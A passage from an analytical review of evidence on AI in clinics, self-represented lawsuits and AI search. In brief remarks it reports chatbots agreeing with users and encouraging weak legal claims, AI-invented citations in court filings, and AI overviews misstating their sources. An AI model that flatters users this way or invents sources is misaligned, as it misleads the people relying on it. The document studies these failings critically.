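The contrast is striking but not conclusive. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the clinic doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large change between the two versions, so these patients were not typical. With so few patients, the clinic doctors' result is compatible with an improvement of up to 13 points, and the academic doctors' result is compatible with an improvement of only seven. The result for all 450 patients is more precise and makes an improvement of more than about four points unlikely.

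The clinic doctors did notice small changes. Plans that lacked a needed medicine became 2.5 percentage points less common, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose by about a quarter.

As an objective check, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many for whom nobody had ordered one. AI advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, which was useful because malaria was rare in the dry season. But it also led them to order more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. Of the 27 anaemia tests they added, only one was positive. The advice did not significantly increase the number of cases they found or the number of patients who would have received the right treatment.

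The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes to each patient's plan. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Per patient, they made about 0.74 changes that brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 0.44 that moved it further away, a net gain of only 0.3.

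Part of the problem was missing information, as in the British study. When the researchers gave the model the clinic doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. The suggestions still included more than one change per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's. The doctor's plan is a useful though imperfect standard, because it comes from someone with more training who had examined the patient.

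### Why better notes may not make patients healthier

Language models are good at writing complete notes in which the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and the treatment fits the diagnosis. If the health worker never asked about an important symptom, the note can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who reads only the note can't notice this, but a doctor who has spoken to the patient may. Penda's software also let clinicians copy AI suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement in their notes may be only in the writing. The earlier Penda study also relied on reviewed records, so its evidence for a fall in errors has the same weakness.

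Good advice also has no effect if clinicians don't act on it. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, and the experts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Unlike the Nigerian health workers, who accepted some bad suggestions, the Kenyan clinicians seem to have lost more by not following good ones.

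Correcting a mistake may not change what happens to the patient. In the Kenyan trial, about 98% of patients treated without AI had no treatment failure. Many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, and others persist because the patient can't afford the medicine or get to a hospital. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which probably left less for AI to correct than at a typical clinic.

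But the outcome measure can also miss a benefit. Much of the disagreement in Nigeria concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors valued the AI's advice to treat it, while the clinic doctors may have thought that the advice did nothing for the patient's immediate complaint or that the patient wouldn't keep taking the pills. The researchers had even told the model to give high blood pressure low priority. If the academic doctors were right, the benefit would be fewer strokes years later, which neither a clinic doctor's rating nor a phone call after 14 days would capture. In Kenya, however, clinicians with AI diagnosed high blood pressure no more often than those without it, so their better notes do not seem to have produced this benefit.

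University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the Kenyan trial's better decisions in its headline. The headline is accurate but leaves out the result on the measure that the researchers had named in advance as the most important. Epocrates quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that translating such gains into "measurable patient benefit is much more challenging".

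### How far the results apply to newer models

The British and Kenyan studies both used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian fieldwork ended in May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, GPT-4o scored 32% to 35% and GPT-5 about 60%. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, false statements in answers to medical questions fell from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with better models.

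But newer models are not better at every medical task. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found that newer ones were no better overall at judging how urgently a patient needs care. Those models are also out of date now, but the result is a reason to test each use separately.

How much a better model would change the results depends on what went wrong. In Nigeria, nearly half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the doctor's, so better advice could make a large difference. In Britain, the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so a newer one would help mainly by asking for missing symptoms and explaining more clearly which possibility matters. In Kenya, the experts approved of most of the alerts they reviewed, so there was probably more to gain from persuading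 clinicians to act on them than from improving the model. The caution that Chen and his co-authors measured is not a fault of old models, since GPT-5.5 was the closest of the six to the hospital's chatbot. Companies could change how cautious their models are at any time.

Agweyu and colleagues regard their result as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Their trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. It enrolled about 800 patients a week, and at that pace a trial of 100,000 would take almost two and a half years. Researchers who used the same model throughout would get a precise result for a model that few people still used, but if they upgraded it during the trial, they would have to work out which version had caused the effect.

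## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer

The AI model tested in a large medical trial may be out of use by the time the results are published. Lawsuits provide faster evidence because US federal courts record every new case and whether each side has a lawyer. But nobody randomly assigned access to AI, so researchers have to infer its effect from these records.

In a civil case, a plaintiff asks a court to make a defendant pay money or do something. Since 1789, Americans have had a statutory right to bring or defend a federal case without a lawyer, which is called appearing *pro se*. For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases had at least one party without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' petitions, which follow different rules.

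The share probably stayed low because suing in a federal court is hard. The fee is $405, about twice the median in state courts. The case must usually concern federal law or involve a dispute over more than $75,000 between people from different states. The complaint, the document that opens a case, must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, whereas most state courts require only enough detail for the other side to know what the dispute is about. A chatbot can explain these rules and draft a complaint within minutes.

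### More cases and more documents

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases filed since fiscal 2005, along with 46 million docket entries (the court's list of each document and event in a case). It also checked a sample of complaints for AI-written text. The federal fiscal year ends in September, but the figures for AI text are for calendar years.

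| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without a lawyer, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year in fiscal 2015–2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

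The rise was concentrated in types of case that Shah and Levy call simple, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, where people had often represented themselves before. For many of these types, the federal courts publish a fill-in complaint form, so much of the work of starting a case is telling a story in a standard format. The share barely moved in complex types such as patent and product-liability cases, which require expert knowledge long after the complaint is filed.

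In June 2026 Or Cohen-Sasson, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, published *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards, and their share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The agreement between the studies makes a calculation error unlikely. But both rely on the federal courts' own records, so their agreement is little evidence of what caused the rise.

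Self-represented cases also have more docket entries than they used to. The average in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court rose by 158%, but cases did not take longer to finish.

Shah and Levy describe this as a growing burden on courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy blame people for using the only help they can afford. The figures partly support the objection, because docket entries per represented case also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, and there are about five times as many represented cases as self-represented ones. If these averages held in every federal court in fiscal 2025, self-represented cases produced roughly 570,000 more early docket entries than they used to, and represented cases about 1.1 million more. But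 an entry from someone without a lawyer probably takes more of a judge's time, since judges must read such filings generously and often have to explain the procedure.

### Finding AI in the text

Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The sample includes complaints by lawyers as well as by people without them. Georgetown Law wrongly describes it as covering only self-represented people, which changes what the 18% means. The complaints came from a public archive that gets most of its documents from lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the sample under-represents people without lawyers.

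With 200 complaints a year, the figure for early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24% by chance alone. Even 13% is far above the rate before ChatGPT, when Pangram flagged one complaint in 800.

This low early rate also answers one of Georgetown Law's criticisms, that detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and wrongly flag people who write in a second language. Such people were also filing complaints in 2019, and Pangram flagged almost none of that year's complaints. Missed AI text is a more serious problem. Georgetown Law cites a study in which detectors' accuracy fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after paraphrasing.

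Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints, all by self-represented people, in civil rights and a mixed category called "other statutory". He scored each complaint on three features that are common in AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary) instead of using a commercial detector. Some people already wrote like this, so he subtracted the share of complaints that scored highly before ChatGPT. The increase was 9.8 percentage points overall, with 13.9 points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on court forms. A form leaves less room for AI prose, so one would expect this difference if AI had caused the increase.

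State courts handle most American lawsuits, and AI may be more common there. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a November 2026 Stanford study of San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in California. More than a third of this year's civil suits in those counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors for legal documents, whose stock phrases make detectors trained on ordinary prose less reliable.

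### AI, hardship or politics

These studies show that people use AI to write complaints. But nobody has established whether AI causes people to sue who otherwise would not have, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Jensen could compare fishing regions that got phone coverage at different times, but ChatGPT became available across the United States on a single day. Shah and Levy therefore say only that the rise is hard to explain without AI, and don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Cohen-Sasson was less guarded, telling Law360 Pulse that it "has to be something to do with" AI.

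They base their inference on timing, the pattern across types of case, and the detected text. The timing fits fairly well. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3.0 points a year afterwards, with no sudden jump at the release. A gradual rise makes sense because people took up ChatGPT gradually. He adjusted for the pandemic, the court and the type of case, but neither study adjusted for unemployment or debt.

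The main rival explanation is economic hardship. People who are short of money can't pay lawyers, and they may have more reason to sue, for example over a lost job or a foreclosure. Georgetown Law notes that household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that in Shah and Levy's own data, self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, while their share went from 10% to 14%. Tashea reports a smaller rise, of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Both increases happened without any help from AI, and the stable 11% is an average that includes a sizeable swing.

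Hardship explains the recent rise less well. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but their number fell. This drop is only weak evidence against hardship, because most debt cases go to state courts. Plaintiffs who can't afford the filing fee may ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's counts, this implies that cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. Unemployment was also below 5% in May 2026, but had reached about 10% after the financial crisis.

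Georgetown Law suggests politics as another cause. In 2025 the federal government dropped or weakened many consumer-protection cases and lost most of its civil rights lawyers, which may have left people to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the large rise in 2025, but not the rise from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office.

The pattern across case types is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shah and Levy defined simple cases as those in which self-representation was already common. Suppose hardship had increased the number of self-represented cases by half in every category. A self-represented share of 50% would rise to 60%, but a share of 3% would rise only to 4.4%, so simple cases would appear to change far more. Cohen-Sasson's categories are more informative. The self-represented share fell by 2.3 points in Social Security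 cases, many of which concern disability benefits, and a general increase in hardship would not easily explain that.

The most direct evidence of how AI could cause lawsuits comes from Vermont. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, almost all of them from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their delayed applications. From 2023, applicants shared instructions online for filing in Vermont's small, fast court with the help of AI. In a popular guide from December 2024, a writer who knew nothing about law described having Microsoft's Copilot draft the papers and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. However, the shared instructions could have attracted many of the fiscal 2024 cases even without AI. The national rise also doesn't depend on Vermont, which accounts for less than half a percentage point of the national share. Filings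 in fiscal 2025 exceeded their pre-AI peak in all but six states.

### How many cases are additional

The court figures put a rough limit on how many lawsuits AI could have added. Suppose the number of represented cases stayed the same. When the self-represented share was 11%, there were 11 self-represented cases for every 89 represented ones. For the share to reach 16.8%, there must now be

89 × 0.168 ÷ (1 − 0.168) = 18.0

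self-represented cases for every 89. The additional ones are then

(18.0 − 11) ÷ 18.0 = 0.39

or 39% of today's self-represented cases. Shah and Levy's raw counts give 44%, because represented cases also increased a little. Their second dataset, in which the share rises from about 14% to 19.9%, gives 34%.

If self-representation would otherwise have stayed at its old level, AI can't be responsible for more than this, and it could be responsible for much less. By the same calculation for 2008–2012, using Georgetown Law's shares, 32% of the self-represented cases in 2012 were additional, and AI caused none of them. Some of today's additional cases may also come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, which would make them new self-represented cases but not new lawsuits. However, the number of represented cases shows no clear sign of such switching.

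The 39% is a share of self-represented cases in fiscal 2025, while the 18% is the share of all complaints in early 2026 that contained AI text. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that AI explains less than half of the increase. In the sample, 10.5% of all complaints in 2025 contained AI text. If lawyers and self-represented people used AI equally, the share among self-represented complaints was also about 10.5%. If lawyers never used it and the sample was representative, that share would be 10.5 ÷ 16.8, or about 62%. The sample is therefore compatible with a share far below 39% or far above it.

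Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a fairer comparison. The self-represented share of civil rights cases rose from 28.2% to 35.6%, so by the same method about 29% of the self-represented cases are additional. Yet the share of complaints that read like AI prose rose by only about 10 percentage points in his two categories combined.

Several things could explain this gap. A person may ask a chatbot whether she has a case, then fill in the court's form in her own words, leaving no AI text to detect. She may also edit an AI draft heavily. Or the remaining cases may have nothing to do with AI. The share of complaints with AI text could also overstate AI's effect, since many people who would have sued anyway now use a chatbot to write their complaints. That share is thus neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of lawsuits that AI caused. Courts could learn more by asking plaintiffs whether they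 used AI and whether they would have sued without it, or by offering an AI adviser to randomly chosen visitors to their self-help centres.

### Filing, being heard and winning

Even if AI caused the whole increase, people might not be better off. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting (the ability to produce a complaint that a court will accept) from access to remedies, such as compensation. AI has probably improved access to drafting, but the evidence on access to remedies is less encouraging. Similarly, AI advice in Kenya improved clinicians' decisions without clearly making patients healthier.

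Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of the cases has hardly changed. If 39% of cases were additional and none of them settled, the share of cases that settled would have fallen from 20% to about 12%. Instead, the number of quick settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the new plaintiffs therefore probably got something, although the records don't show how much, and defendants sometimes pay a small sum just to end a case.

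Cohen-Sasson's comparison is less favourable. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the freely written complaints that read like AI prose, compared with 53.6% of the others. Nearly 48% of the cases with AI-like complaints ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the other cases. The AI-like complaints cited more legal authorities, about six per thousand words compared with 4.4, but a judge deciding whether a claim is plausible looks mainly at the facts. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may encourage people with weak claims when a lawyer would have warned them.

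This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments with AI-like complaints and 8.4% of the others, but the first figure is three wins in 47 judgments, far too few to show a difference. These win rates leave out settlements and most dismissals, so they are higher than Shah and Levy's.

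Individual cases have had mixed results. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son. He found no one, so he and his son used AI, and they have partly defeated one university's attempt to have the case dismissed. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants in Ohio, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help. The judge dismissed her case, though Tyminski thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

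Plaintiffs who lose may also benefit from being heard. Cohen-Sasson cites research on how much people value taking part in a fair procedure, and having a judge read and reject a claim is different from never being able to bring it. But the benefit is smaller if the judge dismisses the complaint before the other side has to respond. It would shrink further if more cases made everyone wait longer, a risk Levy acknowledges in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*.

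### How courts have responded

Some judges have limited what individual litigants can file. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more in his case on his own behalf. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) takes its title from a British Columbia judge's warning in October. Orders like Florida's can stop a person who files hundreds of pages, but they do little about thousands of people who each file once. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-like complaints came from plaintiffs new to the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints.

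Other rules concern disclosure and accuracy. R Street, a think tank, counts 38 states in which courts or bar associations have issued rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's court system discourages such requirements. Invented citations are one reason for these rules. A database of court cases involving AI errors listed 1,353 when 404 Media consulted it, and self-represented people were responsible for 804 of them.

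A third approach is to make courts faster or easier to use. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, and letting judges use AI more. In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, argues for simpler procedures and looser restrictions on who may give legal help. He thinks free lawyers will never meet the need.

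Courts have also begun to use AI. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have tried it at least once, though Shah and Levy report that current guidance forbids them to draft opinions with it. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes a tool called Learned Hand in Los Angeles. Two senior judges there have said it might later help with petitions from prisoners who argue that racial bias affected their convictions. Mistakes would matter more there than in a plaintiff's AI-written complaint, where they mostly waste time and may lose her the case, because a mistake in the court's AI summary of a petition could keep someone in prison.

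## AI search and the supply of reliable information

People who search the web now often see an AI summary, with the source documents a click away. Researchers have measured how accurate these summaries are and how many people still open the documents. It is harder to find out whether anyone will keep paying to produce the documents if few people open them.

A traditional search engine shows a ranked list of links with short extracts, and the reader decides which pages to open and whom to believe. AI search also retrieves pages, but it then gives their text to a language model, which writes a single reply and usually adds links to its sources. This method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about events that happened after its training. Mitra and colleagues point out that it also means the system, rather than the reader, does most of the judging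 of sources.

The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results. Google introduced them across the United States in May 2024 and reported more than 2 billion users by July 2025. How often they appear depends heavily on the query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending American searches run in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 65% of those phrased as questions. Half of the searches were about sport, and three quarters were three words or shorter.

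### Variety and credibility

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI answers with ordinary search results. The researchers ran the same 11,372 queries on Google in seven countries in 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025, producing about 2.8 million results. AI answers were less varied than ordinary results, linked less often to little-visited websites, and cited fewer highly credible sources.

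To score variety, Aral and his co-authors split each AI answer into sentences or bullet points, and each first page of ordinary results into its extracts. A program turned every piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the similarity of two pieces could be calculated. The score is then

variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of pieces

If an answer has three sentences with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its variety is 0.2. AI answers might score low only because one model wrote every sentence in the same style. Aral and colleagues tested this by having a program paraphrase a quarter of the material, and the gap remained.

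However, the score counts every difference in meaning as variety. A page of results that includes two irrelevant links scores higher than one without them. A reader who wants to know the boiling point of water gains nothing from ten different extracts. An answer that leaves out a serious opposing view can also get the same score as one that stays on the subject.

The credibility scores have larger gaps. They come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 9,200 media sources, and covered only 18.7% of the websites in AI answers and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Aral and colleagues also merged the "medium" ratings with the "low" ones. If an answer cites ten websites, typically about two would have ratings. If one is rated high and the other medium, half of the answer's rated sources count as having low credibility.

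Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different rating, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines several expert and public assessments. Reuters scores 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. The rating covered 60% of the AI sources and 49% of the ordinary results. The overviews also drew on a wider range of websites. The five most common ones supplied 20% of their citations, compared with 47% of the ordinary links.

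The two studies used different queries and ratings, and Google may have improved its choice of sources between 2025 and 2026. Scoring each set of results with the other team's ratings would help explain the disagreement. Until then, the claim that AI search relies on worse sources is unproven.

An AI overview can cite a good source and still misreport it. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages the overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The cited pages didn't support about 11% of the claims, or about 1.4 of the 13 claims in an average overview. Some of these unsupported claims may be true. For example, one overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources mentioned that seller. However, about 4% of all claims conflicted with at least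 one cited page. One overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, while its sources described a flight past it.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted the same text less when they believed AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Aral and colleagues infer that references can increase trust in false information. This is reasonable, but the experiment varied the links, not the accuracy of the answers.

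### How often AI gets the news wrong

The best-known audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four AI assistants, in 14 languages. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

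| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Overall, 45% of answers had a significant problem, or about 34% excluding Gemini. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says in its headline that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That overstates the result, because an answer with no sources could count as having a significant problem even if everything in it was true. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, which is still far too high for a news service.

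The results also depended on the questions. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Most users wouldn't do this, and it gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The journalists did not apply the same criteria to ordinary search results or news articles, so the study can't show whether people would be better informed without the assistants.

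On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37%. The full international study does not seem to have been repeated yet. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still gives the 2025 figures, although companies have since replaced the models the study tested.

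Other audits in 2026 had mixed results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But some gave outdated rules as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

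A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, did include ordinary search. It used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Six chatbots handled such questions better than four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The AI summaries above search results also did worse than the chatbots, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). Thirty loaded questions are a small and unusual sample, but they include a kind of question for which a list of links can easily mislead readers.

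AI search can also save time. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which people using it finished their tasks in half the time. They were about as accurate as people using ordinary search when the model was right, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. The time saved helps someone with a simple question, though the experiments on shallower learning suggest that AI search can leave people with a weaker understanding of a subject they want to learn.

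### Clicks, money and new information

Even accurate AI answers could reduce the supply of information. A newspaper pays a reporter to attend a council meeting and earns the money back from readers who visit its website and see advertisements or subscribe. If an AI answer tells them what happened, fewer visit. The newspaper then earns less and may dismiss the reporter, which leaves later AI answers with less reporting to draw on. Mitra and colleagues use the term "paradox of reuse" for the way a search platform can weaken the websites that make it useful.

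*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes a theoretical argument that AI pushes down the price of information. Information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless something limits copying. Copyright is one limit, and the effort of extracting what is useful from a long document is another. AI removes much of that effort. The paper proposes that writers, researchers and others who produce information bargain with AI companies as a group.

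Publishers once made similar complaints about Google News, but it mostly sent them readers. When it closed in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell. However, Google News gave people a reason to click through to publishers' sites, which an AI answer may not do.

The fall in clicks is now well established. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of their Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. That comparison can't show how much of the difference the summaries caused, because Google shows them more often for questions that a short answer may satisfy.

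*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised trial. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people who couldn't. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

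Overviews appeared for 42% of searches. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks as the rest, the loss over all searches is

0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16, or 16%

People did not make up for this by searching more often, and clicks on advertisements in the search results did not change. A June revision described by PPC Land puts the reduction on searches with overviews at 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked after seeing an overview stayed no longer on the websites than people who never saw one, despite Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors. Only about 8% of clicks came from the citations inside overviews. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, which is evidence against a large benefit to users, though satisfaction is a poor measure of whether they found the right answer.

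A study of Wikipedia covers far more people, without randomisation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, because German and Austrian readers did not yet get AI Overviews by default in 2024. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article, and from 624.5 to 556.8 per German one. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%, so the relative change was

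0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945

or a loss of about 5.5%. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. But anything else that affected English articles more than German ones would also appear in the result, and an earlier version of the study, which Xu and colleagues cite, put the loss at about 15%.

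It is plausible that publishers lose income when they lose visits, but this is less well measured. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cite, and those pages lose income when readers don't arrive. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. AI can't have caused the whole fall, because the period starts seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before AI Overviews reached all American users.

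There is less evidence about the supply of new information, and it is mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies finding that people posted fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have asked the chatbot instead, so the decline need not be related to lost income. On Wikipedia, articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, but there was weaker evidence that volunteers edited them less. Comments increased on Reddit, a discussion website that AI Overviews often cite.

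None of these studies measures whether newspapers investigate less because of AI search, or whether later AI answers get worse as a result. Both are inferences, and they could be wrong if AI companies paid publishers enough to make up for the lost visits, or if AI made reporting much cheaper. Agarwal and Sen point out that large publishers can negotiate such payments more easily than small ones, so payments might save national newspapers but do little for the local press.

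### A loss that everyone shares

Trials on individuals are a good way to test whether AI search helps its users. In one such trial, Ash and colleagues (2025) gave voters a chatbot for questions about ballot measures. But these trials can't detect damage to the whole supply of information, however many people take part, because people with and without the chatbot depend on the same newspapers and official documents.

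Suppose that voters in a hypothetical city score 60 points on a quiz about a ballot measure, or 70 with the help of a chatbot. A trial would find a benefit of 10 points. Later, everyone in the city starts using chatbots, and the local newspaper dismisses the only reporter who investigated ballot measures. Voters now score 55 with a chatbot and 45 without one. A new trial would again find a benefit of 10 points, although voters with a chatbot now know less than voters without one used to. The trial would not detect this loss because it measures only the difference between the two groups, and both groups' scores fell by 15 points.

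To detect such a loss, researchers would have to compare whole places, as Jensen did with fish markets in Kerala. Google could switch off AI Overviews in randomly chosen cities for two or three years. Researchers would count the reporters and original local stories in each city and test residents' knowledge of local affairs. A testable claim might be that after two years, cities with overviews will have at least 10% fewer original local stories than cities without them.

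This design would work for local news but not for national news, which readers in every city share. It would also need many cities, because its precision depends on the number of separate news markets, not the number of readers. Residents could still use chatbots, so the trial would measure only the effect of overviews. Google has little reason to run it voluntarily, and Li and Aral doubt that search companies would publish the results of such experiments.

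Without Google's help, researchers can compare countries that got AI search at different times. In late 2025, AI Overviews were available in 229 countries and territories but not in France, so researchers could compare trends in French journalism with trends elsewhere. But France is a single country with its own media laws, and its journalism may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews. Researchers could then compare publishers that opt out with those that don't, ideally after choosing at random who may opt out first, but the comparison might show little difference even if overviews reduce visits to both groups. If one newspaper opts out, Google can write its overview from another newspaper's report, and readers may still have no reason to click on either.

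## AI advice for small firms, pupils and farmers

Kenya has fewer than one agricultural adviser for every 1,000 farmers. Few small shops can afford a consultant, and a teacher with 30 pupils can't tutor each one individually. Chatbots can advise all these people cheaply, but trials with firms and schools suggest that those who had the least advice before often don't gain the most.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

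*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with firms, which took place in Kenya between May and November 2023. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 small-business owners, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

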